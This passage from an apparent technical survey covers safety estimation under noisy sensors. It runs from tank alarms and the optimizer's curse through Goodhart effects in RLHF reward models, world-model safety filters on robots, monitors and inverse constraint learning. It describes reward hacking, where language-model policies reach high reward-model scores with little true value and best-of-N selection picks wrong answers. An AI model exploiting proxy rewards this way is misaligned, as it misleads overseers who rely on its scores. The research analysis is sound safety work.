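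Luijken and colleagues therefore advise fitting a model on measurements like those it will receive, even if more precise ones are available. Researchers who cannot do so can at least estimate the damage beforehand, using seven steps set out in the 2022 paper. In the main steps, they pick one predictor that clinics will measure differently, write down an error model for the difference, take plausible error sizes from the literature and simulate the result. The paper's example is a diabetes model that was validated on measured height and weight but will be used in clinics that ask patients for these figures.

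Its simulations suggest that the check is worth doing. They measured accuracy on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving everyone the average risk. The model scored 0.17 when the measurements were unchanged and as low as −0.17 when they changed, so at worst a clinic would do better to ignore the model.

### A new mix of pressures

A change in how the tank is used can change the risk at a given reading, even if the gauge stays the same. Suppose the plant raises its output and the mean pressure goes from 50 to 55 bar, with the same spread. A reading of 60 now indicates an average true pressure of 57.5 bar instead of 55, and the risk at that reading is 24 per cent instead of 7.9. At the cost-based alarm point of 53.6 bar, the risk is now 5.3 per cent instead of 1, so the alarm point needs to drop to 48.6 bar to keep the risk at 1 per cent.

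An engineer who knows that the safety limit is 60 bar of true pressure, and that the gauge's errors have a standard deviation of 5 bar, can recompute the risk at every reading for any new mean. A program that has learned only the old percentages needs new unsafe moments to learn from.

The engineer must still find out what changed. The average reading will have risen by 5 bar, but a gauge that had drifted upwards by 5 bar in an unchanged tank would give exactly the same distribution of readings. In that case the risk at a reading of 60 would be only 1.7 per cent, not 24. The engineer cannot distinguish the two cases with any number of readings from this gauge, so someone has to determine the true pressure another way.

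### An agent that chooses among plans

In the cases so far, the pressures did not depend on the alarm, but an agent that chooses its own actions can change how often each pressure occurs.

Suppose a program draws 100 plans for running the tank, whose true pressures follow the tank's usual distribution. A safety check discards every plan with a pressure reading above 60 bar. The program then picks the remaining plan with the highest reward. Reward rises with true pressure because a fuller tank does more work.

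The check looks good on a single plan. Only 0.9 per cent of the plans that pass it are unsafe. But every unsafe plan has a higher pressure, and so a higher reward, than every safe one. If even one unsafe plan gets through, the program will choose it. The chance that a freshly drawn plan is both unsafe and reads 60 or less is 0.00828, so the chance of an unsafe choice is

1 − (1 − 0.00828)^100 ≈ 0.56

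The risk would be 8 per cent with 10 plans and practically 100 per cent with 1,000. Under a stricter check that discards every plan above 53.6 bar, a single permitted plan has a risk of about 0.2 per cent, but the best of 100 plans still has a risk of 12 per cent.

A program that chose the plan with the highest permitted *reading* would run a much smaller risk, never more than 7.9 per cent, because it would use only the reading, which the learned risk already takes into account. Choosing by reward is different because the reward depends on the true pressure and so adds information that the reading lacks. The learned risk at each reading therefore stays valid when the agent selects by the reading alone, but not when it selects by anything else that tracks the true state.

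### The optimizer's curse and regressional Goodhart

Selecting by the reading still harms anyone who takes the reading at face value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it is on average worth less than its estimate. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one that was too high.

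Their simplest example, reproduced in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person choosing that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 100 such options, the expected disappointment would be about 2.5.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the wrong figures to a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, although the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

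Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with prior knowledge, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. When both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the correction multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by λ, the reliability ratio. A learner's fitted line applies the same shrinkage. The highest of 100 readings from the tank averages 67.7 bar, and the true pressure behind it averages 58.9 bar, as the flattened relation predicts. Attenuation therefore corrects the optimizer's curse, which would return if an engineer restored the slope to its true value and then chose by raw readings.

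The right correction also depends on its purpose. A safety engineer usually has to choose the best option and estimate the value of the one chosen. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that these two tasks call for different corrections.

In discussions of AI, a similar effect is called regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models a proxy as the goal plus normal noise. A regulator who keeps only the states whose proxy exceeds a threshold selects for noise as well as for the goal, so in those states the goal is predictably lower than the proxy. The paper calls this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

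This may not be a true case of Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the online post where Garrabrant first set out the categories, objects that the regularity between proxy and goal still holds in the selected region. This is correct for the tank. At a reading of 80 bar, the true pressure still averages 65, which would surprise someone who expected 80 but is what the log would have predicted.

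Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal Goodhart is more serious, because the old relation does break down. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. Like a gauge that jams at 58 bar, it may be accurate throughout its tested range, but a search for extreme conditions leads outside that range.

### When large errors are not rare enough

Each extra bar on the tank's gauge adds half a bar to the expected true pressure, however high the reading. This depends on the normal distribution, in which huge errors are extremely rare. If the gauge occasionally gave absurd readings instead, a reading of 500 bar would provide almost no information about the tank, because a fault is far more likely than a pressure of several hundred bar. The same applies to absurdly low readings, so a plan that looks exceptionally safe may be only average.

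*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out this difference for language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers fit a reward model to people's judgements and train a language model to get high scores from it. The score W is the true value X plus an error U. To limit the damage from U, engineers penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the log-ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's outputs.

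Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In their first theorem, they show that if the original scores are heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. To prove this, they move a small probability, c/t, to scores above a very high level t, which raises the average by at least about c. The divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P(score > t)), which goes to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy.

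For example, suppose scores start at 1 and exceed any higher level x with probability 1/x³. Moving a probability of one in 100,000 to scores above a million raises the average by about 15, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 from the original distribution. For a normal distribution with the same variance, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 150.

Their other results say when this matters:

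- If the distribution is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits how far the average can rise.
- The first theorem carries over to language models, because a model builds its text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.
- If the true value is light-tailed but errors make the score heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore have an enormous score, almost no divergence and no more true value than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.
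- If the true value and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper bound, then the best policy's true value grows without limit as engineers relax the penalty.

The same contrast appears when training is replaced with selecting outputs that score above a threshold. Suppose the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected outputs returns to the average without selection. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed, the expected true value rises without limit. These results describe what happens in the limit, and they show that catastrophic policies exist, not that training must find them.

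The reassuring results can fail when the error is not independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is normally distributed and averages zero at every true value, but occurs only when the true value lies between −1 and 1. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from cases in that range, so raising the score further soon stops improving the true value.

### Real reward models

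Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores were approximately normally distributed, except that the result for Starling on random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched directly for inputs with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring input 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, whereas the theorem describes a large gain for little divergence.

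This is only modestly reassuring, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs and examined the tails of two models' scores, not of their errors. It also doesn't explain why earlier experiments by other researchers found that true performance declines when a model optimises a reward model's score too hard. Light-tailed, independent errors should prevent that decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value.

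Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow a normally distributed goal and error to be correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, raising the proxy still raises the goal without limit. Their proof shows that the goal rises by (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) per unit of the proxy, where a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance. When c = 0, this rate is λ. The condition on the variances keeps a + c positive. If a gauge's errors vary more than the pressure and have a strong negative correlation with it, higher readings can go with lower pressures.

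They also construct an example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. As the proxy rises, the goal falls to its minimum instead of only returning to its average, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. So when the error depends on the goal, a heavier tail doesn't necessarily mean greater danger.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a rare output much likelier more heavily. They prove that this limits how far the score can rise even under a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as the standard. Scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under the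 KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalty.

Zhang and colleagues had to create the heavy tails artificially by raising the small model's scores to a high power, because common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Their standard was also a proxy. Limiting how far the score can rise does not guarantee that any of the rise reflects real improvement.

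Light-tailed error can still do harm if it differs between good and bad outputs. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies a language model that writes N answers to a problem and submits the one with the highest reward score. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed, and right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. As N grows, accuracy first improves because of the higher average, then falls towards zero as the highest score increasingly comes from a wrong answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same rise and fall and calls the turning point the hacking threshold.

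This pattern occurs in practice. Yano and colleagues used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Sometimes accuracy fell as the number of samples grew.

They estimate the turning point as

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

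where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the turning point comes at about 3,000 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, it comes at about 7.

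## When the sensor does not carry the dangerous quantity: robot experiments

The tank's gauge is poor, but its readings respond to pressure. A reading of 70 bar indicates more danger than a reading of 50, and an operator can remove much of the noise by averaging several readings with independent errors. In pictures from a colour camera, a pan of wax just below its temperature limit can look the same as one just above it. Averaging more pictures then cannot help, because none of them contains the information needed to tell the two apart.

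In a study first posted in October 2025, Kim and colleagues built two cooking tasks to test how a learned safety rule behaves in this situation. They distinguish two faults. In an estimation gap, as in the wax task, the observations don't show whether the system is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, as in a task where a robot pours from an opaque bottle, the observations show a failure clearly once it has happened but give too little warning beforehand.

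### A safety filter inside a learned model

Both robots use a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings how observations follow from actions. Its encoder produces the latent state, the compressed list of numbers described earlier that the failure classifier takes as input. Its latent dynamics predict the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action, so a program can predict the results of actions without moving the arm.

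In the wax task, the filter calculates the safety value V from predicted latent states instead of true ones. If the ordinary controller's action would make V too low, the filter uses the action with the highest value instead. The pouring robot has a simpler scheme, in which its program predicts the next stretch of motion and switches to a fixed fallback, such as holding still, if the failure probability is too high at any point.

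Safety filters that use images can work well when the images show the danger. In a simulated steering task, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) compared an image-based filter with one that used the true state. Of 250 starting points from which a perfect controller could stay safe, the image-based filter stayed safe from 240 and the true-state filter from 246.

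### Wax: a rescue that leaves the pan on the hotplate

To collect training data, an operator made the arm lift the pan of wax in 180 runs, filmed by a colour camera and an infrared camera. Kim and colleagues trained one filter on the colour images alone and another on the colour and infrared images together. In the test, the ordinary controller left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The filter with infrared did this in all 20 of its trials, compared with 3 of 20 for the colour-only filter.

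The colour-only filter usually took over from the ordinary controller, on average before the wax reached the limit. But its rescue action was to leave the pan where it was.

The models' predictions help to explain this. The researchers gave each world model three steps of a recording and the actions that followed, and had it predict the next 16 steps. The colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for the model with infrared. In one recording, the colour-only model predicted a violation even though the arm lifted the pan. The filter has no basis for choosing to lift the pan if lifting seems no safer than staying. The two models missed real violations about equally often, in 1.8 and 2.0 per cent of all cases, so checking only for missed violations would have shown little difference between them.

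A simulation by the same team shows the fault more clearly. A vehicle starts on a hot disc and must leave before it overheats, but in the colour images it looks burnt only after it has left. The colour-only filter learned to stop on the disc, because a vehicle that stays there never looks burnt in the images, even though it burns. With infrared images, the filter learned to accelerate off the disc in time.

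### Rice: a spill the camera cannot foresee

In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice, and must not spill the rice. The researchers collected 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle, and labelled a frame as a failure if more than five spilled grains were visible. They again trained two world models, one using only a colour camera and one also using a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

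They then did 50 runs with a full bottle, letting a controller trained to spill act without interference. The camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one.

Missing information only partly explains the camera-only model's poor forecasts. If half of all bottles are full and a steep tilt always spills the rice from a full one, the best forecast without touch is a 50 per cent chance of a spill for every bottle. Many of the camera-only forecasts were far lower, so the model was also badly calibrated. More data from the same camera can improve only the calibration.

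### Measuring what an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues propose a test that an engineer can run before a robot does any damage. It uses mutual information, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here X is the observation, not the true state. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before the observation, and H(Y | X) measures the uncertainty that remains after it. Dividing the difference by H(Y) gives a score from 0, when the observation reveals nothing about the label, to 1, when it determines the label.

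Nobody can compute H(Y | X) directly for camera images, so the researchers train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the encoder's output and measure how poorly its probabilities fit the true labels. No classifier's average loss can be lower than H(Y | X), so the result gives a lower bound on the information the images carry about the labels. A low estimate may therefore mean that the probe was too simple to find information that was there.

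| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |

Plain accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the tank's alarm, because unsafe frames are rare. The colour camera judges wax with 87 per cent accuracy, only slightly below infrared. But if a tenth of the frames are unsafe, which roughly fits the published figures, a program that always answers "safe" would score 90 per cent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and on unsafe frames, shows more of the problem. At that share of unsafe frames, the two accuracy figures together imply that the colour probe detects only about a third of the unsafe ones.

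A high score on this test rules out an estimation gap but not a prediction gap. In the rice task, the camera scores 0.962 because spilled rice is easy to see, while touch scores only 0.221, even though the robot needs touch to foresee a spill. To check for a prediction gap, the researchers compared the models' 16-step predictions with what happened. The two rice models had almost equal overall scores on this comparison, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three-quarters of the time.

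### Infrared in training only

The obvious fix is to give the robot an infrared camera. Kim and colleagues also tried a cheaper fix that needs the infrared camera only during training. The model receives only colour images, but it is trained to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. Researchers call such extra training data a privileged signal.

The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The mutual-information score was slightly lower than before, at 0.15, which is unsurprising because the input is still a colour image. But the 16-step forecasts became more accurate. Their F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that receives infrared input. The model seems to have learned from the infrared recordings that lifting a pan cools it, which is true whatever the wax looks like.

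The filter still could not determine how hot the wax was, so it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter that had infrared in use. On the infrared brightness scale, where the limit is 0.75, it took over at 0.52 on average (standard deviation 0.21), compared with 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07) for the filter with infrared. If the scale is linear, these averages correspond to about 67°C and 71°C, a difference that would be noticeable to someone trying to heat the wax without overheating it. The perfect record is also weak evidence of reliability, since 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 80 per cent.

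### Conformal thresholds and their price

For the rice task, the team changed only the failure probability at which the robot stops, not the world model. They set this threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses the ranking of past cases to limit future errors. They ranked 50 action sequences that had caused a spill by predicted failure probability and aimed for a false-safe rate of 12 per cent, which in effect puts the threshold at the sixth-lowest prediction. If the next spill comes from the same conditions as those 50, it is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so its predicted failure probability has at most a 6 in 51 chance of falling below the threshold.

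The guarantee does not depend on how good the model is, because a poor model gets a stricter threshold. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only robot and 0.24 for the robot with touch. With a full bottle, each robot spilled rice in 14 per cent of 50 trials, close to the target rate. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the robot with touch poured in 60 per cent of trials and the camera-only robot in 18 per cent.

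For the camera-only robot, the rates for full and empty bottles are nearly the same, at 14 and 18 per cent, as expected when a score carries almost no information about the contents. A threshold can set the share of full bottles that the robot pours, but the robot will then pour about the same share of empty ones.

The guarantee is also an average over all dangers, so it can hide a danger that the model does not represent. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, demonstrate this with a simulated ball that a planner steers through a maze. The camera shows a block somewhere in the maze, but the world model's encoder, trained only to predict what comes next, does not retain it. They built three filters that differ in where the safety labels enter, and calibrated each to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

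| Where the safety labels enter | All unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the cause | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier added to the finished world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The training of the world model itself | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained on the labels alone | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

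All three filters meet the overall target, but the first accepts more than one in seven of the actions that hit the block. Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the third distinguished them in 86 per cent of pairs. With the third filter, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter, though it hit the walls more often than with the other two filters (in 6 per cent of runs, against 1 per cent or fewer). The experiment covers only one maze and one world model, but it shows that information is sometimes missing because the encoder discards it, in which case a second encoder can recover it from the same camera.

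### Ideal and cautious monitors

A monitor that only raises an alarm has the same limits. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) considers an aircraft coming in to land while vehicles move about the runway. The danger depends on where the vehicles are, but the monitor receives only their perceived positions.

They define the ideal monitor as the one whose risk estimates have the smallest average squared error, given what it can observe. Its estimate is the average risk over all true histories that could have produced the observations, weighted by their probability. The tank's 7.9 per cent at a reading of 60 bar is such an estimate. A cautious monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal one.

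Neither definition guarantees the right answer in a particular case. Skurka and colleagues point out that even the ideal monitor can misjudge the risk, because observations don't match true states. If the gauge shows 60 bar and the true pressure is 61, the tank is certainly over its limit, but the ideal monitor reports a risk of 7.9 per cent and a cautious one might report 10 per cent.

To build a cautious monitor, the team uses simulated runs to learn a hidden Markov model, which lists the possible states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each observation in each state. These probabilities are uncertain for rarely visited states, so the team gives each transition an interval instead of a single number, and the monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those intervals. In a test where one robot watches another, monitors with single probabilities gave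 estimates below the ideal risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval monitors almost always gave estimates above it. In a larger version of the task, the interval monitors took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the others. No method came close to the ideal risk on an airport model with 10,760 states.

Such a model, like a belief, needs the right list of states. When the researchers withheld some variables from the learner, their proof that the model converges to the truth no longer applied. In one such test, a board game, even the interval monitor underestimated some risks.

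### Correcting the model during operation

A world model can also be wrong about things the camera does show. Cao and Bansal use the next image to detect such errors and correct the safety value as the robot works. At each step, their program measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. It sets a radius based on recent distances and replaces the safety value with the lowest value found within that radius of the next prediction. The radius tends to grow after a distance exceeds it and to shrink otherwise.

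One experiment used a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose sharply as the car entered, and the new filter steered it away from the obstacle. A rival filter used disagreement among several networks as its warning sign, but their predictions were all wrong in similar ways, and the car crashed. In 480 runs on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, the new filter also performed best when images were delayed, preventing twice as many failed throws as the strongest rival.

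Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. It also works only if the error is visible in the image. If the camera cannot detect heat, the predicted and inferred states can match perfectly while the wax burns.

In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) present a program that plans for the worst outcome that is still plausible under the world model. They tested it on a robot arm that slides a fried egg onto a plate from a spatula of unknown slipperiness, and failures fell from 44 to 13 per cent. In a simulated pouring task, they fixed all the physical properties, which left only the limited camera view and the model's errors as sources of uncertainty. With one of two controllers, failures were 39 per cent under an ordinary filter and 18 per cent under theirs. The method protects only against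 outcomes in the plausible set, which may not include overheating if the model has never represented temperature.

### Risk gates

Liu and colleagues, whose insulin controller skips the full belief over hidden states, use a learned risk estimate in two ways. Every three minutes, the controller takes the last 24 minutes of glucose readings and doses and predicts a risk ρ for each possible dose. It rules out doses with a risk above 0.25, or picks the least risky one if none qualifies. Among the rest it compares

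(1 − ρ) × highest estimate + ρ × lowest estimate

where the two estimates are the extremes from five networks that each predict how well a dose will work out. A low-risk dose is thus judged by the most hopeful network and a risky one by the gloomiest.

Over 14 simulated days with ten virtual adults, the gated controller, which does not maintain a belief, kept glucose in the target range 82.0 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent for a planner that does. It needed 144 seconds of computing, while the belief planner needed 1,351. Its results on dangerously low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) were mixed. Adults spent 4.2 per cent of the time below that level, less than the 11.6 per cent with the belief planner but more than the 1.9 per cent with two other learned controllers. Adolescents spent 11.2 per cent of the time below it, slightly more than the 10.0 per cent with the belief planner.

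Predicted risk correlates almost perfectly with realised risk (0.998). But the researchers calculated realised risk by applying the controller's own formula to the glucose response that followed, and they acknowledge that this is not an independent clinical standard. The correlation therefore does not show that the formula captures the danger to the patient.

### What no correction can restore

When measurement error only flattens a risk estimate, an analyst who knows the size of the error can recover the true relation. This correction is impossible when safe and unsafe states produce identical observations, which the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls state aliasing. Mootz and colleagues prove that if two states give the same observation, every encoder maps them to the same latent state, so every filter that uses that latent state must treat them alike. A second encoder can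 therefore recover information that the first one dropped, but not information missing from the observation. The proof also applies to states with identical observation histories, though a history can distinguish states that a single image cannot. For example, how long a pan has been on the hotplate is evidence of its temperature.

According to *Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a guarantee computed on latent states can still hold for the real system, with some allowance, if the quantity that the encoder discards decays on its own. A pan cooling on a shelf resembles this case. If the discarded quantity is unobservable, grows, and can reduce safety without limit, no guarantee is possible, and no monitor that works from the encoder's output can detect the problem. A pan heating on a hotplate is closer to this second case.

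Engineers can sometimes calculate in advance a limit on how well any controller can perform with a given sensor. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive an upper limit on the controller's reward. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, derive a lower limit on its cost that holds however much computing power the controller has. This lower limit equals the cost of the best plan made without a sensor when the sensor provides no information about the state, and it falls as the sensor provides more. In a test problem with a known best solution, the limit reached over 80 per cent of the true minimum cost at moderate sensor noise. The calculation requires a model of the system and of the sensor, so an engineer can use it to show that a colour camera is not good enough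 for the wax only after thinking to include temperature in the model.

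## Inferring constraints from demonstrations and comparisons seen through noise

The wax and rice robots learned from recordings that included failures. When recording failures is impractical, engineers can use inverse constraint learning, which infers the limit from an expert's behaviour, as in the earlier grid example. The expert may act on noisy readings, and the learner may also have a noisy view of the expert.

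### Reading a limit from forgone reward

An expert's behaviour reveals a limit only where the expert gives up reward. If a fuller tank earns more but its operator stops at 60 bar, something probably forbids higher pressures. Stopping at 40 bar because nobody needs more gas provides no evidence about the limit.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best choice under a constraint, make this exact. Suppose the operator chooses a pressure x to maximise a reward r(x) while keeping x ≤ θ, where θ is the limit the learner wants to find. At the operator's choice x* there is then a price p ≥ 0 such that

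r′(x*) = p and p · (θ − x*) = 0

Here p is the reward per bar that the operator would gain from a slightly higher limit. If the reward is still rising at x*, p is positive and, by the second condition, the limit is exactly x*. If the reward has levelled off, p is zero and the limit could be x* or anything higher.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) turns the same idea into a two-player game in which the players can be neural networks. One player looks for the behaviour with the highest reward under the current constraint. The other picks the constraint that most penalises this behaviour relative to the expert's. The second player can do well by forbidding everything the expert did not do, so the learned constraint tends to be far too strict.

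To avoid inferring too strict a constraint, Kim, Swamy and colleagues combine several tasks that share it. A kitchen robot, for example, should not break plates whether it is serving food or washing up, and experts on different tasks show more of what is allowed. Identifying the constraint exactly would still take as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a grid with 100 squares and four moves. They consider that goal unrealistic and aim for a constraint that works well on average on new tasks of the same kind. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) instead reduces the strictness by weighing a state's expected reward against an estimate of its safety.

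### Two noises with opposite effects

Noise in the learner's observations can make the inferred limit too loose. Suppose an operator with a perfect gauge holds the tank at exactly 60 bar, while the learner reads the noisy gauge. The highest of 1,000 readings will average about 76 bar, and a longer log will push it higher. A learner that assumes the expert never broke the limit, and treats the readings as true pressures, will conclude that 76 bar is safe.

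Noise in the expert's view makes the inferred limit too strict. An operator who has only the noisy gauge, and accepts a risk of 1 per cent, will keep the reading at or below 53.6 bar. A learner that sees the same readings will put the limit at 53.6. This is harmless as long as the learner applies the limit to readings from the same gauge, because it already includes a suitable margin for that gauge's noise. But if someone treats 53.6 as a limit on the true pressure, a plant with a perfect gauge gives up 6.4 bar unnecessarily. With the noisy gauge, a careful engineer would add a second margin and stop at a reading of 40.7 bar, which the tank normally exceeds 91 per cent of the time.

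Experts also keep a margin because machines cannot stop instantly. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable instead of the states in which it has already happened. A driver who never hits a tree also never gets into a position where hitting it is unavoidable, so a learner that sees only safe driving cannot distinguish the two sets.

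Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that drove around a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions of the car. For the agile version, the learned forbidden region closely matched the obstacle. For the sluggish version, it was larger and resembled the region where a crash was unavoidable. An agile car that uses the constraint learned from the sluggish one will be too cautious. They suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only what all the learned constraints forbid. Demonstrations from experts with gauges of different quality might similarly help to separate the margin kept for sensor error from the actual limit.

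The distinction matters in practice because engineers also build safety filters on constraints learned this way, as in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025).

### Correcting for the learner's view

Early work on noisy demonstrations dealt only with noise in the learner's observations, and aimed to recover rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017), the learner is a hidden robot that wants to slip past a patrol. It can rarely see the patroller but can always hear movement. It has an observation model, which gives the probability of each sound for each state and action of the patroller. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each possible patrol route is, given the sounds and the current guess at the patroller's rewards, and refitting the rewards to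 those routes.

This uses more information than picking the most likely route, but the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. The short paper reports no experiments. It also assumes that the patroller knows its own state, so it does not model an expert who keeps a safety margin because of a poor sensor.

*Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger, 2023) connects noisy demonstrations to attenuation bias. It aims to recover the weights in an expert's objective when the constraints are already known. The KKT conditions give a regression in which the inputs come from the demonstrated actions and the outcome is always zero, so all the noise is in the inputs. This noise biases ordinary least squares, and adding more demonstrations does not remove the bias.

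They solve this by treating the expert's ideal actions as unknown too and estimating them together with the weights. They prove that one version for normally distributed noise converges to the right answer for linear systems with quadratic objectives and flat-sided constraints. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) also allows for noise in the recorded states. Someone who only wants to copy the expert's actions can sometimes remove the bias with an instrumental variable or a second proxy.

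### Recovering the limit behind the expert's margin

Chiu, Zhang and Chou (2025), in *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations*, deal with the expert's noise directly. Their expert makes a plan in advance and then corrects for disturbances using noisy, incomplete readings:

action = planned action + K × (reading − planned reading)

K is a table of numbers that sets how strongly each action responds to the current and earlier readings. The expert chooses the plan and K so that the constraint holds even for the worst possible noise.

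To apply the KKT conditions, the learner needs a formula for the expert's margin. Chiu and colleagues get one from system-level synthesis, a technique that describes a controller by its effects instead of its settings. It replaces K with a table Φ that converts noise into deviations from the plan:

true state = planned state + Φ × noise

If the noise has known bounds, Φ gives the largest possible deviation, which is the margin. For example, if the tank's pressure can stray at most 5 bar from the plan, the constraint on the plan is "planned pressure + 5 ≤ θ". If the expert plans for 55 bar even though a higher pressure would earn more reward, the limit θ must be 60 bar. A learner that ignored the margin would infer a limit of 55 bar.

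The learner works in three steps:

1. It subtracts each demonstration from the next. All of them share a plan, so the plan cancels out. The differences in actions equal K times the differences in readings, and least squares gives K.
2. It uses K and the known dynamics to work out the plan.
3. It calculates Φ and the margin, then finds every value of θ for which the KKT conditions hold.

Noise in the readings does not attenuate the estimate of K in the first step, because the expert reacted to the readings and not to the true state. Attenuation does occur if the learner's copy of the readings differs from what the expert saw. The paper calls this difference transmission error and proves that the resulting errors in K and the plan grow at most in proportion to it.

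The first two steps recover the expert's plan and K exactly if there is no transmission error, the dynamics are linear and the demonstrations are varied enough. Exact recovery usually takes more demonstrations than there are readings in each demonstration. The third step may leave several candidates for θ, so the learner accepts a new plan only if it is safe under all of them. Because the true θ is always among the candidates, this guarantees that the learner accepts no unsafe plan.

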